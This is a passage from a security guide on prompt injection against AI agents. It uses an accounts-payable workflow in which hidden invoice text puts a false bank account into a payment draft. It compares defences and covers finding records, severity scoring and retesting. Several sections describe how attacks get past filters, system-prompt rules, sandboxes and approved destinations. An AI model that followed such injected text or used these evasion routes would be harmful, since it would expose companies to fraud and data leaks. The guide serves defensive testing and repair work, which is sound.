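PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model tested, because they removed harmless content the agents needed.

The filters did worst when the user let outside text choose the action, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. Adaptive attacks got past PIGuard in 54.2% of these cases, compared with 17.3% when the user specified everything. An attack on an open-ended task can look like ordinary data, so a filter that searches for commands can miss it. Narrowing the task may help, although Ma and colleagues compared different tasks, not precise and vague versions of the same one.

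Dingeto and Leeney's filter, AgentRedGuard, has much better results. It is a small text classifier trained on 660 attacks and 3,070 harmless examples from business software. It caught 99.2% of 133 attacks in four applications that were not in its training data. In scenarios where attacks had worked on the undefended agent, it cut the success rate from 86–88% to 10–11% on three models. It adds about 39 milliseconds per tool result on an ordinary processor.

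AgentRedGuard flagged none of 110 realistic harmless texts. By the rule of three, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.7%, or about eight false alarms a day in a department that receives 300 invoices daily. PromptGuard 2, a filter from Meta, caught none of the attacks. AgentRedGuard had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on attacks from the same benchmark, while the other filters were not trained on tool results.

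The main weakness of the evaluation is that Dingeto and Leeney replayed the same attack texts with the filter on, so no attacker tried to get around it. They say the filter recognises surface features, such as imitation audit-log entries and certain kinds of web address. An attacker can change those. Detection fell to 85.5% for attacks written by GPT-5.4-mini, which had written none of the training examples. When the researchers trained the filter without attacks that substitute a false recipient, such as a false account number, it caught 81.7% of those attacks.

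### Marking and isolating untrusted text

The spotlighting defence, which marks outside text, adds almost no overhead, but the attacker's words still reach the model. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks nearly always got past spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Isolation means giving the outside text to a model that has no tools and can return only a narrow answer. Willison describes a published design in which an agent must find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is relevant. An injection can make that answer wrong, but it can't pass a command to the agent.

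The company loses more information as the answer gets narrower. If model A can return only a supplier number, an amount and a due date, it can't pass on a supplier's note about a disputed delivery, and false values in the right format still get through.

### Cutting permissions

NVIDIA's red team tested a range of agents over six months, most of them connected to chat systems. When an agent was exploitable, NVIDIA usually found the same four failures:

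- The agent did not restrict who could use it. Several agents held one employee's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network.
- Its tools allowed an attacker to run arbitrary code.
- Nothing limited its outgoing network connections.
- It could read passwords and access tokens in plain text.

The most common defence NVIDIA encountered was a system prompt telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model as judge. Testers often defeated this defence by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging. One agent wrote and ran a program that gave the testers remote control. NVIDIA's list of failures is useful for deciding what to check, but it doesn't show how common they are, because NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested or how many had each failure.

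These failures are mostly permission faults, which the company can fix itself. Specialists from the SANS Institute and Amazon Web Services recommend refusing every tool call unless a rule allows it, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026). They also advise applying the user's permissions when the software retrieves data, so that records the user isn't allowed to see never reach the model.

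Ma and colleagues tested this approach with Progent, which limits an agent's tool calls to a policy based on the user's request. On GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, compared with 52.4% with no defence. Progent reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by at most seven percentage points, and removing a permission the agent never needed does not reduce it.

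Permission limits can't stop an attacker from misusing the permissions an agent needs for its job. Model B must be able to write payment drafts, so an invoice containing a prompt injection can still make it write a bad draft.

### Sandboxes and limits on outgoing connections

A sandbox restricts which files and systems a program can reach, and limits on outgoing connections control where it can send data. NVIDIA's testers worked more slowly and less reliably against agents with strict network limits, because they had to do everything through the agent. They still got some agents to reveal passwords in the chat, so NVIDIA recommends keeping secrets where the agent can't read them, in addition to sandboxing. NVIDIA makes one of the sandboxes it suggests.

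An article from the security company Sophos, republished by SC Media, notes that many agent products leave their sandbox off by default, and that agents have escaped from some sandboxes. Even a perfect sandbox wouldn't stop an agent with legitimate access to both secrets and the internet from leaking the secrets. Sophos suggests a separate program that holds the password, makes the connection and returns only the result. The agent chooses an action from a fixed list and never writes the network request itself.

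Attackers can also exploit approved destinations. In one of the Copilot flaws that Cato found, the agent saved a document containing a link to Microsoft's own storage. A background service then inspected the file and visited the link, delivering the stolen data. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that lists of approved commands have made some attacks easier, because the attacker needed only commands on the list.

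In accounts payable, blocking outside images closes the data-leak path but does not stop an attack that inserts a false account number, because that attack does not need to contact an outside server.

### Checks in the receiving system

The payment system, database or web page that receives a model's output can check it. For example, a web page can encode text before displaying it, and a payment system can compare an account number with the supplier record. These checks rarely make the workflow less useful, and they keep working when the company changes models.

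A check can exist in the settings without taking effect. Meged also attacked Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, in the configuration Google recommended for untrusted input. Gemini CLI ran a command without enforcing a restriction that the operator had set. In its advisory, Google rated the problem's severity 10, the maximum. Testers should therefore attempt the forbidden action instead of reading the settings.

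### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, prevents outside text from choosing actions. It builds on Willison's earlier "dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

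1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, which gets the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email. The planning model never sees it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The program accepts only text in the form of an email address.
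4. The interpreter tags the address as coming from the email. Anything the program derives from the address gets the same tag.
5. Before the reminder goes out, a policy checks the tags. It can allow a known recipient and refuse an unknown one, or ask the user.

The dual LLM pattern lacked the last two steps. An injection couldn't add an action to the plan, but it could make the second model return the attacker's address, and the assistant would then send the message there.

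DeepMind reports that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the result as nearly all attacks eliminated, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. In later tests, Ma and colleagues also found CaMeL effective against attacks, the best of ten defences, but it caused the largest drop in performance on ordinary tasks for four of five models. Those were all small, fast models, which may be worse at writing a correct program in advance.

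According to *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL is also significantly slower than filters and prompt-based defences, because it must write a program, sometimes rewrite it after an error, and call the second model for each piece of untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that developers also have to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, since the planning model writes code for data it hasn't seen. That is a modest, one-time job, but writing and maintaining the policies is ongoing work. DeepMind's paper lists this work as a limitation, along with users tiring of approval requests.

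In accounts payable, a CaMeL program could take the amount and due date from an invoice and the account number only from the supplier record. Hidden text in the invoice could then change the amount, but not the recipient. A real change of bank details is harder to handle, because the new number has to come from outside the company. The policy would have to refuse every such change or again rely on a clerk to check it.

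### Related designs and their use in products

Microsoft's FIDES, described by Salem, Tople and colleagues (2025), labels data by whether it is trustworthy and who may see it. The software combines the labels of everything the agent has read and checks them before each tool call. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex's assistant reads confidential sales figures from Priya and a question about them from Marco. Only Alex may see the combined information, so the assistant can't send Marco a reply on its own, which prevents a leak even though nobody attacked the system.

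The labels can also block useful work. Once an agent has read one untrusted email, everything it does counts as untrusted unless someone removes the email from its context. *APPA* (2026) proposes a way to recover from this. It reports no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs, in which agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that FIDES's confidentiality guarantee doesn't cover information that leaks through the agent's choice of steps.

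These designs are only beginning to reach products. Sophos wrote in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that no mainstream agent software, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub's Copilot agent, had adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM pattern. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) then announced FIDES for its Agent Framework on 20 May, as an experimental feature that developers must switch on. GitHub's command-line Copilot has an experimental version of FIDES that covers only some tools. Microsoft publishes no figures on how many companies use either in live systems. A company could build on them in late 2026, but would be an early adopter.

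Developers also need to know the default settings. FIDES treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If the accounts-payable developer forgot to label the mailbox, the software would treat every supplier's email as trusted.

### Training and monitoring, or limits outside the model

Some specialists expect better models and constant monitoring to make the risk tolerable. In Help Net Security's *Engineering trust* (2026), a security lead for Fitbit's health coach argues that fixed patterns can't recognise attacks written in ordinary language, so a company needs an AI to defend its AI. *Learning to Inject* makes the related objection that CaMeL gives up the flexibility that makes agents useful, because it commits to a plan before reading any data.

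Willison rejects this approach because attackers search for whatever a defence misses. In his view, a detector that catches 99% of attacks fails as a security measure. The SANS and Amazon specialists likewise say that "The model is never the control". Microsoft adds that monitoring an agent's actions after the event can detect damage but not prevent it.

Few people defend only one of these positions. The Fitbit security lead also recommends minimal permissions and human approval for sensitive actions. Anthropic uses training and classifiers, but says they affect only what an agent tends to do, so it also sets hard limits. For example, a password that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it, whatever the model does. Fogel wants both monitoring fast enough to stop an attack in progress and limits on what a compromised agent can do.

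In practice, people disagree about which actions may depend only on a model's resistance to prompt injection. The answer depends on how often an attacker can try and whether the company can undo the harm. In Anthropic's tests, 2% of attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts. A 2% chance of a misleading meeting summary is tolerable, but the same chance of sending €40,000 to a criminal probably isn't, especially when the attacker can send another invoice at no cost.

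Limits outside the model also fail, as the Gemini CLI and Copilot cases show. A faulty rule may let the same attack through every time, whereas a resistant model fails only occasionally. But a tester can often find a faulty rule in one attempt and confirm the repair in another, while a 0.1% failure rate takes thousands of attempts to measure. For irreversible actions, the case for outside limits is therefore stronger. Training and filters still help by reducing the number of bad drafts that reach those limits.

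### Three repairs for the false account number

The team is considering three fixes: filtering incoming emails, requiring a call to a number already on file before bank details are changed, and removing model B's ability to draft such changes. Suppose three suppliers a day ask to change their details, a call takes ten minutes, and entering a change by hand takes five.

| | Email filter | Required call | No drafts of changes from model B |
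|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden "missing" account number** | Stops the versions it recognises | Stops the change to the record | Leaves the false number in the ticket, where a clerk may copy it |
| **Open request under a false name** | Probably lets it through | Stops it | Has no effect |
| **Daily cost** | Up to eight good invoices held, at AgentRedGuard's upper limit | 30 minutes of calls | 15 minutes of typing |

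If the filter stops 90% of the hidden requests, the chance that an invoice gets false numbers into a draft falls from 30% to 3%. An attacker who sends 50 invoices still has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. An attacker who adapts to the filter would succeed more often.

The required call blocks this attack path only if the supplier database enforces it and the payment system pays only the account in the record. Otherwise, a payment draft with the false account number could still reach the bank. The rule also fails if a clerk records a call that never happened, or if an attacker changes the supplier's phone number first, so staff must confirm phone number changes through the old number. Changes must wait when staff are too busy to call.

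Removing model B's ability to draft changes offers less protection than it seems to, because model A still writes the false number into the ticket. But the team should remove any permission that lets model B's account edit supplier records directly. Model B can write drafts without that permission, so removing it wouldn't affect the clerks' work.

The required call is the best of the three repairs, because it stops both frauds in the table and doesn't depend on how the attacker words the request. Model B can keep drafting changes, since a false draft can't alter the record without a call. A filter would be worth adding if false drafts started to waste much of the clerks' time.

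## Tracking findings to closure

The accounts-payable team has chosen a repair, a rule that requires a phone call, but a developer still has to build it and a tester has to try to get past it. Until then, hidden text in an invoice can put a false account number into a draft. The team needs one record of the evidence, the repair and the person responsible, and may have to keep it for months.

### What goes in a finding record

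Someone who wasn't at the test should be able to repeat it from the record alone. For the hidden "missing" account number, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow and version | Accounts payable, release of 8 January |
| Models and settings | Exact versions of models A and B, their full instructions, their tools and the setting that controls randomness |
| Path | Hidden invoice text, ticket, model B's draft |
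| Inputs | The 50 invoice files as the testers sent them, and the 50 control invoices |
| Log | Everything each model received and produced, and every tool call with the account that made it |
| Result | Test number in 15 of 50 drafts, and in none of the 50 controls |
| Harm reached | A false number in a draft. The testers stopped each run before a clerk saw it. |
| Possible harm | Later payments go to the attacker if a clerk approves the change |
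| Cause | The supplier database accepts a new account number that nobody has confirmed |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable |
| Dates | Found on 14 January, repair due on 13 February |

The record needs to include the number of attempts and the original files, because pasted text would skip the PDF program. A developer who tries one of these invoices once has about a 70% chance of seeing nothing wrong and may conclude that the testers made a mistake. With ten invoices, the chance of seeing nothing wrong falls to about 3%.

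The record needs separate fields for the harm the testers demonstrated and the harm that could follow. The testers showed that the false number gets into a draft, but not that a clerk would approve it. If the record claimed that an attacker can redirect payments, the head of accounts payable could fairly object that nobody had tested that.

### Joining findings that have one cause

In January, the testers also sent an email under a false name that openly asked for a change of bank details. Suppose a clerk approved it without calling the supplier. Although this attack used no hidden text, it too would have succeeded because the database accepts unconfirmed account numbers. The team should group the two findings under that cause.

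Two findings can usually share a record if one change would stop both attacks. The required call would stop both of these. But if the database checks for a recorded call only when the request comes from the approval screen, someone could still use model B's account to edit the supplier record directly. That finding has the same harm but a different cause, so it needs its own record.

When findings are joined, each should keep its own evidence, and the testers should retest each one, because the developer may build the call into the screen for email requests but forget to add it to the screen for invoices.

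One attack can also have two causes. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a program that uses a model to write database queries and display the results. Prompt injection let an attacker run code through the display function. The record for such an attack should list the injection and the code execution separately, because different people may have to fix them.

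### Who owns the repair

A prompt injection finding may belong to the workflow's team, even though the model is what followed the attacker's text. The model's vendor can't see the supplier database or decide what model B's account may do. Van Tuyl expects most useful findings to come from what identity a company gave its AI system, what that identity can read, and what it can do, all of which the workflow's team controls.

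Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* reaches a similar conclusion. In it, the company's technology chief blames the low repair rate for AI flaws largely on weaknesses inside models, which customers often can't fix. He advises them to block the model's access to data instead of waiting for the supplier. He also recommends continuous penetration testing, which Cobalt sells, but customers can block access without buying anything.

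The owner of a finding should be a person who can change the process or pay someone to change it. For the unconfirmed account number, this is the head of accounts payable, even though a database developer will do the work. If the owner were the "AI team", the finding could stay open indefinitely while the team waited for a better model.

### What CVSS leaves out

Most security teams rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10. The base score depends on the assessor's judgment of how an attacker reaches the system, what access and help from users the attack needs, and how much damage it does.

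CVSS has no field for how often an attack succeeds. The closest fields, attack complexity and attack requirements, each have only two values. An injection that works 30% of the time can therefore get the same score as one that works 1% of the time.

The harm also depends on the workflow. A false account number does almost no harm in a summary that nobody uses, but in a supplier record it can redirect every later payment. CVSS 4.0 partly addresses this by scoring damage to connected systems separately, but the assessor needs to know which systems those are. Even experts can score the same flaw differently, as Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database did with EchoLeak.

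MITRE's CWE-1427 covers software that builds prompts in which the model cannot tell the developer's instructions from outside text. It gives no severity, because the consequences are "entirely contextual". It is a useful label for grouping findings, but MITRE notes that indirect prompt injection may need a different entry. MITRE still labels the entry incomplete and last changed it on 30 April 2026, according to CVE Find's *CWE-1427* (2024).

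The entry is less reliable as a guide to repairs. In one example, MITRE adds a few sentences to a model's instructions telling it not to reveal a secret, and claims that this significantly reduces the risk. The adaptive attacks described earlier give good reason to doubt that. MITRE also says the secret shouldn't be in the instructions at all.

### Microsoft's classes

Microsoft (2023) announced a separate severity classification for AI flaws in August 2023. For prompt injection, Microsoft considers what the attacker achieves and whether a user has to do anything:

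- **Critical:** the attacker takes another user's data or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf, and the user does nothing.
- **Important:** the attacker does the same, but the user has to click at least once.
- **Content-related issue:** the attacker only influences what the model writes. Microsoft assesses these cases separately, under its principles for responsible AI.

Microsoft also considers how easy the attack is, so a success rate can affect the rating, but it publishes no formula. It treats getting a model to reveal its system prompt as out of scope.

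These classes are quick to apply and connect the rating to a result. Their main weakness for a business process is that they count any click as user interaction, so a finding gets the same class whether the clerk catches 95% of false drafts or 5%.

### OWASP's scoring system

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with the CVSS 4.0 score and adds to it according to how the agent works:

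uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F / 10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and stored memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1.00 if criminals already use the attack, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if the attack is theoretical. M is 1.00 with weak or no protection, 0.83 with partial protection, and 0.67 with strong, tested protection. Scores of 9.0 or more are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, and lower scores Low.

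In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker slowly shifts the goals of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. This scores 2.1 on CVSS but 7.1 on AIVSS. When there is such a gap, OWASP advises companies to restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the underlying flaw would barely reduce the risk.

AIVSS is still a draft. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March, and the security vendor Spektion still listed that version in mid-2026.

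Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a proposed scoring scheme from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The scheme scores severity and likelihood separately, which CVSS base scores don't do. But it covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, not fraud through a company's workflow. The Forum is collecting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scheme in the meantime.

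### Rating the false account number

To rate the hidden account number, the team assumes a clerk would approve the draft. Anyone can send the invoice over the internet without a login, but the attack needs a clerk's action. It seriously damages the accuracy of the supplier records. With no other damage, the CVSS 4.0 score is 6.9.

For AIVSS, the team scores the ten factors:

- One point each for control by natural language, because the ticket's wording shapes the draft, and for variable behaviour, because no program checks the account number.
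- Half a point each for tools, context, limited insight into the models' decisions, stored records and contact with another agent.
- Zero for autonomy, changing identities and self-modification, because a clerk approves every draft and both models use fixed accounts and settings.

The sum is 4.5. A working demonstration exists, so the uplift is 3.1 × 0.45 × 0.97, or about 1.35. Nobody has measured the clerks' catch rate, so their review counts as weak protection and M stays at 1.00. The final score is 8.3.

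The table also shows how the ratings would change if model B could edit the record without a clerk.

| Scheme | A clerk must approve the change | Model B can change the record alone |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | 6.9, Medium | 8.7, High |
| AIVSS | 8.3, High | 9.4, Critical |
| Microsoft | Important | Critical |

AIVSS and Microsoft's classes both put the finding in their second-highest category, but new evidence would affect the two ratings differently. If the team planted test drafts and found that the clerks catch most of them, it could count the review as partial protection. The AIVSS score would then fall to 6.9 (Medium), while Microsoft's class would stay the same because an attack would still need a click. If the team rated only the harm it had demonstrated, a false number in a draft, Microsoft might treat the finding as a content-related issue.

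Neither scheme has a field for the 30% success rate. The AIVSS factor for variable behaviour doesn't measure it, since an attack that works every time varies less than one that works half the time, and changing that factor from 0 to 1 would raise this score by only 0.3. The team should therefore report the success rate next to the severity rating.

AIVSS also tends to give high scores. Seven of OWASP's ten worked examples score Critical and three score High, whereas their CVSS scores range from Low to Critical. All ten assume weak protection, which is the default. If a company used the default everywhere, almost every finding might look urgent.

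### From open to closed

| State | What it means |
|---|---|
| Open | A second person has reproduced the finding, and it has an owner. |
| Contained | A temporary measure blocks the harm. |
| Fixed | The permanent repair is running in the live process. |
| Retested | Someone who didn't build the repair has run the closing test and saved the result. |
| Closed | The result met the threshold, and the tests are in the regression suite. |
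| Accepted | A named person has agreed to tolerate the remaining risk until a stated date. |

The hidden account number becomes an open finding on 14 January. The next day, the head of accounts payable suspends all changes to suppliers' bank details, which contains the problem. Three suppliers a day ask for a change, so after ten working days the clerks have 30 requests and five hours of phone calls waiting. The suspension needs its own end date, because staff under this pressure will start making exceptions.

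On 29 January, the developer installs two repairs. The database now enforces the required call, and the payment system pays only the account in the record. The developer also instructs model A to leave a missing account number blank. The finding is now fixed, but it should not be marked closed yet, because the developer has tested only whether the new rule works in normal use.

### Retesting with old and new attacks

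The two repairs need different tests. For the database rule, the testers try every available route for changing the record without a call, including the approval screen, model B's account and any bulk import. They also try changing a supplier's phone number first. A single success means the repair has failed.

The new instructions for model A can only make false drafts less likely, so the testers begin by running each of the 15 invoices that worked in January several times. MITRE also recommends repeating the same test case. If one still works, they can stop and return the finding to the developer.

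If the old invoices fail, the testers have learned only that the repair stops text the developer has already seen. A tester who knows about the repair should then spend a day or two on adaptive attacks against it. These attacks keep changing during the search, so their failures don't give a clear upper limit on any single success rate. To get one, the testers should choose the most promising techniques, write a final set of invoices and run it unchanged.

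The team has to set the threshold before this final run. It might require no successes in 300 attempts, which by the rule of three puts the true success rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. At a 1% rate, an attacker who sent 50 invoices would still have a 39% chance of getting a false number into at least one draft. The threshold is acceptable here only because the database won't change the record without a call.

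If any of the 300 attempts succeeds, the developer should change the repair before the testers run another 300. Rerunning the test on the same repair and reporting the best result makes a faulty repair more likely to pass. A repair with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing one run of 300 attempts, but a 22% chance of passing at least one of five runs.

The strict threshold also rejects some good repairs. A repair that fails 0.1% of the time has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 attempts. The team could allow one failure in 475 attempts, which keeps the same 1% limit and lets this repair pass 92% of the time. This takes 175 more attempts, which is little extra work if a program does the checking.

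### The regression suite and reopening

After the finding closes, the testers add the old invoices, the new ones and some controls to the regression suite, where a program checks each draft for the test account number.

Mozilla's AI security team, 0DIN, does something similar for AI models. It pays researchers for new attacks and turns some of them into automated tests. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announces a free scanner with 179 community tests and six from the team's reward programme. Such tests can supplement a company's suite, but they attack a model through its prompt and don't cover tickets or supplier records, so the company still needs to write its own tests for those.

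The suite also needs a rule for reopening findings. If an attack changes a supplier record without a call, the team should reopen the finding immediately. Whether to reopen it after a single false draft is less clear, because the closing threshold allows a small failure rate. If the true rate is 0.5% and the suite runs 20 invoices a night, a false draft will appear about once every ten nights. The team could repeat the full closing test after the first false draft.

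The team should also repeat that test whenever model A or B changes, although the check on the database rule remains valid.

A reopened finding should keep its original number and date. If the team opens a new record each time, an attack path that returns three times in a year will look like three small problems that the team solved quickly.

### Reporting a flaw to a supplier

Some repairs depend on another company. Suppose the approval screen loads outside images from model B's explanation, and the screen's supplier offers no way to switch them off. The testers should send the supplier a report with the product version and settings, the smallest example that reproduces the flaw using invented data, the number of successes and attempts, and a description of the harm. The report should ask for a reply by a specific date and state whether the testers' company plans to publish the flaw.

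Suppliers are more likely to accept a report that shows an effect on someone else. Microsoft classes an odd answer from a model as a content-related issue, but an answer that leaks another user's data as a security flaw. The testers should therefore show a fake supplier record arriving at their server, not just an unexpected image on the screen.

Some suppliers do treat prompt injection as a flaw to fix. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 19 cases. In one from August 2026, prompt injection could make versions of Amazon's Strands Agents Tools before 0.8.0 run shell commands without asking for consent. In an older case on GCVE, attackers could use prompt injection to read a private issue in GitLab, which released three corrected versions. Both flaws were in products built around a model, where the supplier had a specific protection to repair.

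Other suppliers decline to make a change, as ServiceNow did when it told Costello that its agents' settings were intended. The team should then ask for the reason in writing and check whether its report showed real harm. It can add missing evidence and resubmit the report, or contact other customers and a national cyber agency.

The finding stays open in the meantime. The supplier's answer affects who can repair the flaw, but another supplier's data can still leave the company. To prevent this, the accounts-payable team can block outside images in the clerks' browsers, hide model B's explanation, or buy another approval screen.

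### Accepting a risk for a limited time

Suppose the team blocks the images on the clerks' two office computers, but a clerk occasionally works from a laptop that the IT department can't configure until June. The company may decide to accept the remaining risk until then.

Someone with authority over the possible loss has to approve the decision to accept a risk. The developer shouldn't approve it, and neither should the head of accounts payable, who wants the invoices paid on time. OWASP recommends a committee that must approve high-risk agents before release, so that people at the right level knowingly accept the risk. A smaller company can give the job to its finance director.

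The entry might read: "The finance director accepts that a supplier record could leak when a clerk uses the laptop. This acceptance ends on 30 June, or earlier if the company changes model B or lets more staff use laptops." The entry should also explain why a repair isn't possible now and what would make the decision wrong. On 30 June, the tracking system should reopen the finding automatically. Without an expiry date, the acceptance could remain in force after the laptop has been replaced and the finance director has left.

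### How often companies fix AI flaws

Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 penetration tests that Cobalt carried out over five years at nearly 3,000 organisations. Cyentia calls its analysis independent, but Cobalt supplied the data and benefits from results that make testing look necessary.

Testers rated 32% of findings in AI and language-model systems high-risk, compared with 12% of findings in all tests. Organisations resolved 38% of the high-risk AI findings, the lowest rate for any type of test. That rate was up from 21% in the previous edition of Cobalt's report.

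The typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the 38%, which is for a type of test rather than a typical organisation. The 2025 edition allows a better comparison because it gives both rates as shares of findings. Companies resolved 69% of serious findings in all tests and 21% of those in language-model tests. AI findings may also be newer on average, which would have given companies less time to fix them.

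Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026), which is marketing material, overstates the result when it claims that two serious AI flaws remain open for each one that a company fixes. At a 38% resolution rate, the number is about 1.6.

The median organisation takes 39 days to resolve high-risk findings of any kind, although many aim for seven, according to Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report*. The best organisations resolve half of these findings within 10 days, while the slowest tenth take 249 days.

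Cyentia Institute also found that organisations with a continuous testing programme were 4.5 times as likely to resolve critical findings within three days as those that tested occasionally or for compliance. Continuous testing may not be the cause, since organisations that can afford it may also have more developers to fix what it finds.

Thirty-nine days would be a long time to leave the false account number uncontained in accounts payable, because an attacker could send an invoice every working day. The 30-day deadline in the record is reasonable only because the team suspended changes to bank details on the second day.

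### Measures that mislead

Managers often ask for the number of findings because findings are easy to count. But the number rises when testers work longer or record each reworded attack separately, and falls when they stop looking. A team that groups findings by cause will also report fewer than one that doesn't.

Counts of real incidents can mislead too. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that OWASP attributes the small number of recorded prompt injections to a "defense effect", in which companies work so hard to block the attacks that few successful ones appear in public databases. This explanation is plausible but unproven. The count could also be low because criminals rarely try or because victims don't notice.

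An average repair time leaves out the findings that nobody has repaired. Suppose a company fixes eight of its 20 high-risk findings in five days each and still has the other 12 open after 200 days. Its average repair time is five days, but its half-life, the time it takes to resolve half of the findings, is more than 200 days. Cyentia recommends the half-life as the main measure partly because it reflects how completely a company repairs its flaws as well as how quickly.

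| Misleading measure | Better measure |
|---|---|
| Number of findings | Number of separate causes still open, with the days spent testing |
| Average severity score | Number of open findings in each severity band |
| Average repair time | Half-life, and the age of each open high-severity path |
| Share of findings marked as fixed | Share closed after an independent retest |
| Number of accepted risks | Number past their expiry date |

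OWASP warns against averaging its scores because the step from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10.

The share of closed findings that later reopen is also useful, but only when reported with the number of retests. A rate of zero could mean that the repairs work or that nobody has checked them since the model changed.

Managers should see these figures directly from the finding records rather than rely on summaries from each department. In Cobalt's survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners, 57% of executives believed their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of the people who did the repairs agreed.
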